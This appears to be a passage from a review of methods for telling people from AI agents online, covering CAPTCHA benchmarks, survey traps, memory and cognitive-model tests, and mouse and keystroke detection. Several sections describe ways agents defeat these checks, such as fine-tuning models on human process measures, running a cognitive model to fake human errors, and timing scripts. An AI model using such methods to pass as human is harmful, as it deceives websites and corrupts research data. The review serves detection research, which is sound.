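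Attackers can also buy solutions from commercial services, which combine software with human workers. The services that Ousat and colleagues tested defeated puzzle-based defences every time, but succeeded only 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3. Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would be vulnerable to these services, because a correct answer doesn't show that the agent submitting it solved the puzzle.

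Background scores have a different weakness. Whether reCAPTCHA accepted an AI agent depended heavily on the browser and account the agent was using, so the same agent could pass in one setting and fail in another. A good score is therefore evidence of a familiar browser, but it does little to show whether a person has delegated the task to an agent working in their own browser.

### New puzzles for new machines

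Researchers are still looking for puzzles that separate people from current agents. Liu and colleagues designed 27 new puzzle types, and *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 tasks about objects in space. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) and *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) test types closer to those already in use. The table gives each study's success rates for people and for the best machine.

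| Study | Puzzles | People | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February | 27 new types | 98.8% | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Song and colleagues, June | 10 familiar types | – | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September | 20 familiar types | 94.1% | 71.7% (small model trained on these types) |
| Ding and colleagues, November | 125 spatial tasks | 94.1% | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |

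Liu and colleagues chose their puzzles to produce a wide gap between people and machines, so the 5.9% is weak evidence of a return to the gap of 2003. They kept a type of puzzle only if one of Google's models solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. Several types also exploit agents' reliance on screenshots. In one, a shape is visible only while the dots that form it are moving, so no single screenshot shows it. Ding and colleagues object that such puzzles test what screenshots can convey, and an agent that processed video might not have the same difficulty.

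Their own tasks avoid timing and motion. In one, the player moves a sofa around the corner of a corridor, sees where it gets stuck and tries again. People took 33 seconds per task on average. The three strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screen. GPT-6 Astra did worst on tasks that involve following a scene over time, solving 52% against 95% for people. At its highest reasoning effort, which was tested on only one set of puzzles, its overall success rate rose to 83.2%.

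If a website used one of these tasks as its test, it would wrongly accept GPT-6 Astra 74% of the time and wrongly reject people 6% of the time. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Repeating the test could help, as von Ahn's group proposed. If the results are independent, getting both error rates below 5% would require 33 tasks with up to four mistakes allowed, which would take a visitor about 18 minutes. Against the 83.2% version, it would require 91 tasks with up to nine mistakes allowed, or about 50 minutes.

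The familiar types leave less room for repeated attempts. In the study by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, the two people who set the human baseline solved 65.5% of the image-recognition puzzles, and the small trained model matched or beat them on 4 of the 20 types. Given five attempts, the model solved 86% of the puzzles overall, which matters on websites that let visitors try again.

Song and colleagues also made the puzzles harder by checking whether the clicks and drags fitted a genuine solution. On the eight puzzle types with this check, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%. Without a figure for people under the same rules, the fall does not show how well the check separates people from machines.

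### Traps inside surveys

Survey researchers can hide a puzzle among ordinary questions. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* describes "cognitive traps", which exploit weaknesses in vision-language models, which interpret both images and text. The researchers start with a weakness that computer scientists have documented and attribute to how these models are built. They then write a question that people can easily answer by looking at it but that a model with this weakness should get wrong.

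Researchers tested six traps on 1,007 people from the recruitment site Prolific and on 526 agents that they deployed themselves, including ChatGPT Agent and Google's Project Mariner. The traps caught 97.1% of the agents and flagged 4.1% of the people. Traditional attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, caught 2.3% of the agents. A person was therefore about 33 times as likely as an agent to pass the traps. But if one respondent in 20 were an agent, about 45% of those flagged would be people.

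The rate for people may be slightly too high. An earlier version of the study, *Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps*, calls the Prolific participants "assumed human", so some of those flagged may have been using agents. The rate for agents may overstate how well the traps will work in future, because the researchers have published them and an agent's designer can practise on them.

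The researchers also tried the traps on 34 leading models released over two years. Newer models did not steadily get better at them, because each new design removed some weaknesses and introduced others. The researchers therefore expect a continuing supply of traps. A survey company would also have to retest its traps whenever a new model appeared, to see which ones still worked.

A lab that studies eating disorders had more mixed results, which the psychologists Catherine Walker and George Bizer of Union College and two of their students describe in *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* (2026). ChatGPT's agent could complete surveys in a way that was hard to distinguish from a person's, but it behaved differently from people on video tasks, online games, open-ended questions and reCAPTCHA. Some of these differences may not last, because open-ended answers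 depend on the model and its instructions, and the reCAPTCHA result may depend on the agent's browser. Video and games resemble the puzzles that Liu and colleagues found hardest for agents in early 2026, since both require the agent to follow events between screenshots.

### A test that people should fail

Some websites now want to admit only AI agents. Moltbook, for example, is a social network where agents post and vote, but a person could join by pretending to be an agent. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for such sites that reverses the usual puzzle by setting a task that is easy for an agent but that a person can't finish fast enough.

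The test has three rounds. In each, the visitor receives a dense technical text, averaging about 500 words, and a question with a short answer, and has 15 seconds to reply. The later texts refer back to the earlier ones, so the visitor must remember them. Answering also requires comprehension, which is meant to exclude a simple script that could quickly do arithmetic or search for keywords.

Xu and colleagues ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic. Its median response time was 7.1 seconds, and in 18 sessions it stayed within the time limit in every round it reached. But a wrong answer ends a session, and they recorded only 47 of a possible 60 rounds, so at least seven sessions ended before the third round and the agent passed at most 13. They did not test any people, but calculated from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need about 148 seconds per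 round. That leaves a wide margin even if some people read much faster than average.

A person can still pass by giving the test to an agent. Xu and colleagues consider someone who uses a language model as an assistant and argue that any human step would take too long. They say that if the model does everything, it counts as an agent and should pass. They also concede that the test cannot exclude a person whose tools are fast enough. Their reasoning makes sense if the test only has to check that an agent produced the answers, but the person who sent the agent can take over as soon as the test ends and write the posts by hand.

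The reverse test should remain useful longer than a CAPTCHA, because human reading speed will not improve as AI does. A very fast answer is strong evidence of a machine, but the test cannot identify people, because a machine can wait before answering, as the player in Turing's sample exchange did.

### Who fails when puzzles get harder

An ordinary CAPTCHA works only while people can do something that machines can't. Von Ahn and colleagues knew that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They answered that websites could switch to a new problem when that happened, and that the old puzzle would still have protected them until then. This strategy requires new problems that nearly everyone can solve in seconds but machines can't, and these become rarer as machines improve.

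The design of a CAPTCHA also helps attackers close the gap. Software must be able to produce endless puzzles with their answers, which are ideal for training a model. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 solved examples of their own tasks, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of an open model more than 250 times its size. The trained model also got better at interpreting videos of real rooms and at pointing to where a robot should act. The training that weakened the test therefore also produced the useful progress expected under the 2003 argument.

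When the gap between human and machine performance narrows, a website can make its puzzles harder or set more of them, which is likely to shut out people with disabilities first. The formal definition permits this because it requires only that a share α of people can pass, regardless of who fails. Von Ahn and colleagues mention that colour-blind people may fail a puzzle that depends on colour. The newest puzzles rely heavily on sight, and many also require precise dragging. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people more than others. The human success rates in these studies do not measure that burden. Those reported by Ding and colleagues, for example, come from three of the researchers.

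The usual remedy is to offer an alternative, such as spoken words for blind visitors to type. *Using Aesthetic Judgements to Distinguish between Humans and Computers* (Al-Fannah, 2018) recommends one for a CAPTCHA that asks people to pick the ugly picture out of nine. But an attacker can choose the alternative too, and Ousat and colleagues note that ordinary speech-recognition software has defeated audio versions. A website must then either accept that its test is only as secure as the easiest version or remove the version that some visitors need. Repeating the task doesn't avoid the problem. Under the 33-task rule, a person whose poor eyesight or unsteady hand reduced their success rate to GPT-6 Astra's 74% would be turned away about 95% of the time, as often as the machine.

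## Limits of human memory and thought as evidence

A tester can look for answers that are too good to be human, or for mistakes that people rarely make, instead of setting tasks that machines can't do. Such a test can stay easy for people as machines improve. The player in Turing's sample exchange would have passed a crude version of this test, because it added slowly and got the sum wrong.

An output measure is what an agent achieved on a task, such as its accuracy or score. A process measure is how the agent went about the task, such as the order of its clicks or its pattern of errors. An impostor's designer can lower its score with a line of code. Making it err where a human would is harder, so most research focuses on process measures.

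### Remembering too much

In a digit-span task, the participant sees a series of digits one at a time and then repeats them in order. The span is the longest list the participant gets entirely right. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave this task and nine other memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. People averaged 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat 20.

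A person has to hold the digits in working memory, which keeps a small amount of information available for use. A language model can look back at the digits because they are still in the text it is processing. More capable models keep this advantage. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse models of how people read. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' vast training data and their superior memory for both that data and the current text.

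The same mechanism may also leave models with a weakness. Huang, Sun and colleagues argue in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) that standard memory tasks don't show that models have working memory, because models can consult the text instead. A tester could therefore ask an agent to think of a number without revealing it, then check whether its answers to questions about the number are consistent. But an agent that keeps private notes could write the number down to stay consistent.

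Telling a model to behave like a person does little to limit its memory. Wang and colleagues tried one prompt that asked models to simulate a participant in a psychology experiment, and another that also reminded them that people have limited memory. The first prompt made no difference to any model's digit-span results, and the second helped only a few models. GPT-5.4 was no better at simulating human memory than less advanced models, and both prompts made its scores less human in a task about which people live in which cities.

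Forcing the model to forget worked better. Wang and colleagues built an agent that could store only four short notes while it studied the material, and then had to answer from the notes alone. The limit of four comes from a common estimate of how many chunks of information people can hold in working memory. The agent's scores came much closer to people's, especially on the working-memory tasks, but its pattern of forgetting didn't always match theirs. A test that only counts remembered digits is therefore easy to defeat, and examining the errors provides more evidence.

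### Turning a memory model into a test

Psychologists have studied errors in serial recall, the general form of the digit-span task, for more than a century. People remember the first and last items best. *Reconstruction of Temporal and Spatial Order Information* (Paron, Healy and Kahana, 2026) found the same pattern when people had to put items back in order. People also tend to swap neighbouring items, so they are more likely to turn 4-9-2-7 into 4-2-9-7 than into 7-9-2-4.

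A cognitive model is a computational model of human memory, attention or choice that predicts behaviour, including errors. To turn one into a test, the tester first collects answers from people and adjusts the model's settings until it gives those answers the highest possible probability. One setting might control how quickly the memory of an item's position blurs. The tester then fits a second model to answers from machines. When a new agent takes the test, the tester calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the agent's answers under the human model divided by their probability under the machine model.

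Suppose that when people swap two digits in a nine-digit list, the digits are neighbours 70% of the time, while a machine that makes mistakes on purpose picks two positions at random. Only 8 of the 36 possible pairs are neighbours, so the machine's swaps involve neighbours 22% of the time. Each swap of neighbours then has a likelihood ratio of 3.15 in favour of a human, and each swap of more distant digits has a ratio of 0.39. If only two of an agent's ten swaps involve neighbours, the ratios multiply to about 0.005, or 200 to 1 in favour of a machine, even if the agent's score is exactly average for a person.

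Perfect recall is weaker evidence of a machine than it seems. Suppose a typical person gets a nine-digit list right one time in five and a language model 99 times in a hundred. If everyone performed at the typical rate, ten perfect lists in a row would favour a machine by almost nine million to one. But if one person in a hundred always gets the lists right, through a trained memory or by writing the digits on paper, the ratio is only about 90 to 1, and more lists would hardly raise it. The human model must therefore describe how people differ as well as the average person.

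In *Are they human?*, Schug and Lake (2026) applied cognitive modelling to a standard serial recall task. They could distinguish online participants from language models, even when they had specifically instructed the models to mimic the limits of human working memory. Their result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that prompts are a poor way to produce human forgetting, but it does not cover models trained to forget.

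A good cognitive model could also help an impostor. Anyone who has a copy can run it to generate answers with bowed curves and swapped neighbours. A language-model agent would only have to recognise the task and pass it to the cognitive model. The tester could then detect the impostor only through differences between the cognitive model and real people, or with a task that the agent didn't recognise.

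### What a cognitive architecture adds

A model of serial recall covers one task. A cognitive architecture uses one set of mechanisms to explain behaviour across many tasks. A leading example is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed. It stores each fact as a "chunk" with a level of activation, which determines how easily a person can retrieve it. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, give the formula for the activation A of a chunk:

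A = B + Σ W<sub>j</sub> × (S − ln fan<sub>j</sub>)

B is the chunk's base level, and the sum runs over the cues in the question. W<sub>j</sub> is cue j's share of attention, and S is the maximum strength of an association. The fan of a cue is the number of facts that involve it.

For example, suppose someone has learned that the lawyer is in the park, and "lawyer" and "park" each receive half of their attention. If each word appears in only one fact, both fans are 1 and their logarithms are zero. If each appears in three facts, the fact's activation falls by ln 3, about 1.1. In ACT-R, retrieval time rises exponentially as activation falls, so with standard settings retrieving the fact takes three times as long. People do slow down in this way, which psychologists call the fan effect.

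A cognitive architecture such as ACT-R would let a tester check whether one set of human characteristics could explain an agent's behaviour on several tasks. If the agent's designer had imitated human performance on each task separately, the agent might seem to have a poor memory in one task and an excellent memory in another. Real people are also better at some things than others, so the check works only if the tasks draw on the same abilities. It would not catch an impostor that runs ACT-R.

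Language models share some quirks of human memory. Cao and colleagues found that they also show a fan effect. As the models learned more facts about the same people and places, they still recognised almost every true fact but increasingly accepted false combinations. After studying a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream", people often falsely remember seeing the word "sleep", and the models made the same kind of error. But the models didn't show the bowed curve at the list lengths tested, and they had less trouble with meaningless material than people do. A tester should therefore check any supposed sign that an agent is human against current models before using it.

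### Matching averages in a reading task

Psychologists can check for many small, well-measured effects in how people process language. In the maze task, a participant reads a sentence one word at a time, choosing at each step which of two words can continue it. In *Of Bots and Men*, a study from Utrecht University, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues (2026) sent an AI agent a link to such an experiment. They asked it to imitate human response times and to answer about 95% of the comprehension questions correctly. The agent could write its own program to do this.

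The agent's average accuracy and response times closely resembled people's, but its response times at particular points in the sentences did not. It slowed down more than people do at the end of a sentence, and it did not slow down at a point in complex sentences where a theory of human memory predicts that people will.

Link and colleagues combined such differences in two classifiers. The first was trained only on human data and flagged anything unusual. It caught every agent run, but only 35% of the participants it flagged were agents. The second was trained on data from both people and agents, and the two together made no errors. Link and colleagues then told the agent to imitate people on all the measures the detector used. The second classifier still caught 90% of the agent's runs without flagging any people.

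This is good evidence that a verbal description of human behaviour isn't enough for an agent to reproduce it. It is weaker evidence for a general detector, because the classifier had already seen examples from the same agent, and another agent might leave different traces.

### Thirty short tasks

The largest comparison of process and output measures is *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, by Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, which appeared in May 2026. They assembled 30 tasks, most of them standard experiments in cognitive psychology, each with at most ten trials and taking less than a minute. They recruited 100 people through Prolific and kept data from 97. They also collected 50 runs each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025.

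In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, the player repeatedly chooses from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. The output measure is the player's success, and the process measures include how often the player stays with a deck after a win and switches after a loss. The collection also included picture CAPTCHAs, which people and agents solved about equally well, though they clicked on the pictures in different orders.

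People's and agents' scores did not differ significantly on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, Rmus and colleagues trained one classifier on the process measures and another on the score alone. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Tasks | Process measures | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with matched scores | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 17 with different scores | 0.87 | 0.80 |

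The 0.55 is unsurprising, because Rmus and colleagues selected those 13 tasks for their similar scores. The more important result is that the process measures worked equally well in both groups. They had some advantage from numbers alone, since each task had one score but usually several process measures. The line between the two kinds is also blurry. In a task about completing sequences, the "process" measures include accuracy at each level of difficulty. (The two score-only figures imply an average of about 0.69 across all 30 tasks, but the paper gives 0.77 without explaining the difference.)

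Some of the gap may come from how the agents took the tests. In a visual memory task, people saw coloured squares flash on the screen and disappear. The agents received the picture of the squares together with the question, so they didn't have to remember anything. In another task, people lost points for each tile they revealed and were told to keep this penalty low. The printed instructions to the agents don't mention the penalty, though their screenshots may have shown it. An agent that revealed more tiles than people did may have been following different instructions. The printed prompts also didn't ask the agents to act human, so this part of the study tested agents that weren't trying to pass as human.

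Three of the four authors (Milena Rmus, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal) work for a company named Proof of Human, so they have a commercial interest in tests of this kind. But the study reports how to defeat the tests, which makes it more useful than a demonstration against only unprepared agents. Roundtable's *Proof of Human*, on a research blog where Agrawal also publishes, describes verifying visitors by looking for similar patterns in ordinary web use, such as typing.

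### Centaur and its critics

To find out how well a machine could imitate the process, Rmus and colleagues used Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from the text before it. Rmus and her co-author Thomas Griffiths of Princeton also worked on Centaur.

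Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had left out of the training. On average, Centaur gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for cognitive models designed for particular experiments and 56% for the original Llama (geometric means, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on an experiment about logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

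An impostor has to produce choices, which is a different task from predicting someone else's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until the odds suddenly reverse. A program that always predicts that the player will repeat the last choice will be right most of the time. If the same program plays alone, it will stay with the first machine long after the odds have changed.

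Centaur had a milder version of this problem. When it played alone, it adapted to the reversal less well than the original Llama, and in some runs it never switched. In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left to make, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in the same task, Centaur's average winnings and its willingness to try uncertain options resembled people's. These findings can both be true because the two groups measured different features of Centaur's play.

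Other critics point out that nothing in Centaur limits its memory. O'Grady (2025) reports in the news article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that, without such limits, simple changes to an experiment can make the model's behaviour wildly implausible.

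Centaur may also predict choices without using information about the task. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur largely failed to follow it and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. On two of the four tasks, it did so even when given only the sequence of earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, similarly found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in people's sequences of choices. When they removed those sequences, Centaur fell behind the specialised models on some tasks.

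These experiments do not show that Centaur ignores the task entirely, since Liu and Ding found that it predicted best with the original instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, says the broader programme survives because the study covered only four tasks, but that the burden of proof has shifted.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Such a model could fit any regular data, including data from non-humans. Binz and colleagues offer some evidence that Centaur has learned something specific to people. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's moves 64% of the time and an artificial player's 35% of the time. That does not refute the objection, because someone could train the same kind of model on the artificial player.

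An impostor only has to behave like a person, so whether Centaur explains the mind matters less for detection than for psychology. But a model that relies on sequences of earlier choices should be easier to detect in a task where those choices provide little guidance.

### Training agents to pass

Rmus and colleagues tested imitation on three tasks that they could express as text: the Iowa Gambling Task, the task about revealing tiles at a cost, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the card-sorting test, players must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. The researchers trained a new classifier to distinguish the 97 people from eight models that had no special training. An imitation passed if the classifier gave it at least a 50% probability of being human.

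They trained five open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. The first was to predict each choice that people made, as Centaur does, but on a single task. A model trained this way can still drift away from human behaviour, because small errors in individual choices add up over a game. The second way added a penalty for each process measure on which the model's behaviour over a whole game differed from the human average:

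penalty = Σ w<sub>k</sub> × ((model's value of measure k − human mean) / human standard deviation)²

One measure in the gambling task is how often a player repeats the previous choice. If the model has just picked deck C and gives C a probability of 0.30 on the next turn, its tendency to repeat on that turn is 0.30. The program averages this tendency over the game and compares the average with the human mean. Training then changes the model to shrink the difference.

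The table gives the share of runs that passed as human. The first column uses the process measures available for training, and the second uses other measures from the same task. For the third column, each model trained on one task and then played another.

| Model | Same measures | Other measures, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0–18% | – | – |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |
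| Trained on choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on choices and process measures | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The 70-billion-parameter model passed 90.5% of the time after training on the process measures. The smallest model, which could run on an ordinary laptop, passed 74% of the time. Training took only one graphics processor, at most 180 steps and data from about 50 people. An attacker who knew the tasks could pay 50 people to play them, then train a model on their data.

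How human-like a model appears also depends on the measure. The 70-billion-parameter model fooled the classifier most often, but its average behaviour was further from the human average than that of any other model trained in the same way. The penalty compares averages, so it doesn't force a model to vary as much as people do. A tester could therefore check a group of accounts for too little variety, although this would not identify an individual agent.

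The lower pass rates in the second and third columns are the best argument for process tests. In *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal concludes that the approach is robust when an agent doesn't know how the tester will evaluate it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that models trained on one task did not learn to behave like people on another. Rmus and colleagues didn't test a model trained on all 30 tasks. Centaur, which was trained on 160 experiments, passed more than twice as often as the models facing an unfamiliar task. Broader training might therefore help an agent pass as human, though some of Centaur's training experiments resembled the ones in the test.

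Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically so that agents can't prepare for them. The tester would have to collect data from people for every new task, because the classifier needs examples of how humans perform it. Once the task was in use, an attacker could collect the same data.

### From an AUC to an error rate

An AUC of 0.88 sounds high, but it can leave a single task almost useless as a barrier. Assume that the scores of people and agents both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The AUC then depends only on d, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

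AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. An AUC of 0.88 corresponds to a d of about 1.66. To reject only 5% of people, the tester must set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the human average, which is almost exactly the agents' average. About 49% of agents therefore pass, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9.

Adding the scores from five independent tasks of the same quality multiplies the distance between the averages by √5 relative to the spread, giving a d of 3.72. With the threshold again set to reject 5% of people, only about 2% of agents pass, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 50. At less than a minute per task, the test would take under five minutes.

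Results on real tasks aren't independent, because the same causes affect several of them. A tired person does worse on most tasks. A designer who gives an agent a four-item memory makes it perform more like a person on every memory task. Agents also come from different programs, so one trained on the whole set may pass all five tasks, while a carelessly built one may fail them all. If the scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3 among people and among agents, 19% of agents pass the five-task test instead of 2%. At a correlation of 0.5, 31% pass.

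Rmus and colleagues found generally low correlations between measures from different tasks, which is encouraging for combining tasks. But their classifier combining all three text-based tasks had an AUC of only 0.89, while three independent tasks with an AUC of 0.88 each would have reached about 0.98. The comparison is loose because the combined classifier was tested on a different set of models and the three tasks may have been weaker than average. It still suggests that adding tasks will help less than it would if they were independent.

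### How wide is the human range?

A test can compare an agent only with the people its designers have studied. Rmus and colleagues recruited their 97 participants through one recruitment site. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States who had already completed more than 100 studies. The data behind Centaur come mostly from Western, educated people in rich countries, as its designers acknowledge.

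Age can make a person more or less likely to be mistaken for a machine, depending on the test. In a test for superhuman memory, an older person who forgets more digits looks less like a machine. The people most likely to fail that test have excellent memories or write the digits down. But an older person could fail a classifier that flags any difference from younger people's patterns. The maze-task classifier trained only on human data shows the risk, since almost two thirds of the participants it flagged were people.

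Illness can produce some of the errors that a tester might attribute to a machine. Namazova and colleagues note that the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is among the most widely used clinical assessments of mental flexibility. The model Centaur often kept following the test's old rule after it had changed, as do many patients with frontal lobe damage. The tile-revealing task comes from research on people who had used drugs. Psychologists adopted these tasks partly because results vary with a person's health, so they are risky as tests of whether an agent is human.

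Human results also vary with language and culture. Digit spans tend to be longer in languages with short number words, such as Chinese. Another task in the collection by Rmus and colleagues measures how often players reject an unfair offer of money, and that rate differs greatly between societies.

A recent dispute shows that researchers can mistake unusual people for machines. A group at Utrecht suggested that strange response times in one of its datasets might come from bots. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times don't imply bots. The Utrecht researchers accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but also showed that agents built with prompts alone could complete three standard experiments.

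Combining tasks catches more machines, but it can also wrongly reject many more people who differ consistently from the reference group. Suppose a group of patients scores one standard deviation closer to the machines on each task, under the same assumptions as before. A single task that wrongly rejects 5% of people in general would reject 26% of these patients. Five independent tasks would reject 72%, because the small differences add up just as they do for machines. Lowering the threshold until only 5% of the patients failed would let through 57% of machines, more than a single task does at its original threshold.

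## Movement, timing and signals from body and brain

A language-model agent can reproduce many human answers and some human errors, but it has no body. A tester can therefore look for traces that a body leaves, such as the path of a mouse cursor, the time a key stays down, or the faint change in skin colour with each heartbeat. These traces mainly help to show whether a living person is present.

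### What nerves and muscles impose

Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954, predicts how long a person takes to move a hand or a cursor to a target. A common form is:

time = a + b × log<sub>2</sub>(distance / width + 1)

The width is the size of the target, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the device. If a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, a person reaches a button 100 pixels wide in 0.40 seconds from 300 pixels away, in 0.55 seconds from 700 pixels and in 0.70 seconds from 1,500 pixels. The distance more than doubles each time, but the movement takes only another 0.15 seconds. The law also holds for movements of the feet and lower lip, and for people working underwater.

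Fitts's law reflects the imprecision of muscles. A fast movement lands less accurately than a slow one, so people usually make a quick first movement and then correct it. *Intermittent Active Inference* describes Crossman and Goodeve's widely used model, in which every small movement takes the same time and misses by the same fraction of the remaining distance. If each movement leaves a tenth of the remaining distance, two movements leave a hundredth of the original distance and three leave a thousandth. The number of movements, and so the total time, therefore grows with the logarithm of the distance divided by the target's width, as in Fitts's law.

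Mouse paths show these corrections. In *Pupillometric investigation into the speed-accuracy trade-off in a visuo-motor aiming task*, participants moved a cursor to 600 targets. The first, fast phase lasted 197 milliseconds on average and covered 92% of the distance. The last 8% took 40% of the total time. A script that slides the cursor to a button at constant speed shows neither phase.

Human reaction times also have a characteristic distribution, in which most responses fall close together and a long tail of slow ones stretches to the right. *On the efficacy of procedures to normalize Ex-Gaussian distributions* sets out a traditional explanation that divides a response into two stages. In this account, the time to decide follows an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones, and the time to select and carry out the movement follows a normal distribution. The sum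 of the two times follows an ex-Gaussian distribution. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* gives its mean as μ + τ and its standard deviation as √(σ² + τ²), where μ and σ describe the normal part and τ describes the slow tail.

For example, if a person's μ is 400 milliseconds, σ is 40 and τ is 100, the mean is 500 milliseconds and the standard deviation is about 108. About one response in 5,000 is faster than 285 milliseconds. An agent whose delays followed a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would respond that fast 2.3% of the time. Over 100 independent responses, it would have a 90% chance of being that fast at least once, compared with about 2% for the person. A tester who compared only averages would miss this difference.

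In the Stroop task, a person sees a word such as "blue" in green letters and must name the colour of the letters. People are slower when the word and the colour conflict, because they read the word automatically. Roundtable, a company that sells tests based on such behaviour, claims that bots respond equally fast either way. Its evidence is an online demonstration with a simple bot, and the company concedes that someone could easily write a bot that copies the human pattern. A tester could make copying harder by looking at the whole distribution of response times. *Evidence accumulation in the integrated and primed Stroop tasks* explains that an experimental manipulation can change the shape of the distribution as well as shift it. A bot that added the same delay to every conflicting word would shift the distribution without changing its shape.

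A simulated body can produce these patterns too. *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity* describes a simulated human arm that learned to reach for targets. Its movements sped up and slowed down smoothly, as people's do, and the harder ones ended in a series of corrections.

### From a mouse or keystroke record to a score

A web page can run a small program that records the time of every key press and release, and the cursor's position many times a second. A detector then calculates features from this record, such as hold time and path efficiency. Hold time is the time between pressing a key and releasing it. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance between two points divided by the distance the cursor travelled, so a 625-pixel path between points 500 pixels apart has an efficiency of 0.8. The detector also records which features are missing, since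 a visitor who never scrolls has no scrolling speed.

A test based on movement or timing depends on how much more often people produce a given value than agents do. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that can illustrate this for the length of a mouse click. In recordings of people, clicks lasted 110 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The researchers assumed an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 for a simple script, and 85 and 25 for a script designed to look human. If all three distributions are normal, a person is about 1,500 times as likely as the simple script to produce a 110-millisecond click, but only 1.4 times as likely as the script designed to look human.

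The features are related, since a fast typist is likely to have both short hold times and short gaps between keys. Detectors therefore usually learn from labelled examples how the features occur together. Many use XGBoost, a program that builds a large number of small decision trees. One tree might test whether the gaps between keys vary by more than a certain amount and then whether the cursor's path curves. The program adds up the trees' results to score each possible label, such as "human" or "agent".

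### Browser agents that make no effort to hide

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven browser agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, completed 1,000 sessions each. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times.

Three of the agents pasted their text. The agents that typed left less than 10 milliseconds between keys on average, and these gaps were far shorter and much less varied than people's. People also often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. None of the agents moved the cursor continuously between clicks, so it just appeared at the next target.

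An XGBoost classifier with 50 behavioural features separated people and the seven agents almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none, was 0.9994. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. The fall shows that the classifier had partly learned how each visitor behaved on particular pages. It doesn't show how many agents would have passed as human, because some of the errors may have been confusions between one agent and another.

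Adding information about the visitor's browser and computer raised the scores on unfamiliar tasks to at least 0.93. But the students used their own computers and the agents ran on a few machines, so this information may have helped the classifier recognise the laboratory's equipment.

Missing cursor movement is also a less reliable sign than these results suggest. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT did move the cursor between clicks. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) had already warned that newer models vary their mouse movements slightly, though it still recommended recording them.

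Detectors designed for older bots do worse. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to distinguish people from simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors misclassified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the sessions as human. The fourth, which used XGBoost, classified every session correctly, but the researchers consider this result brittle because it depended on features such as missing scroll events. A commercial detector trained on real bots might have different error rates.

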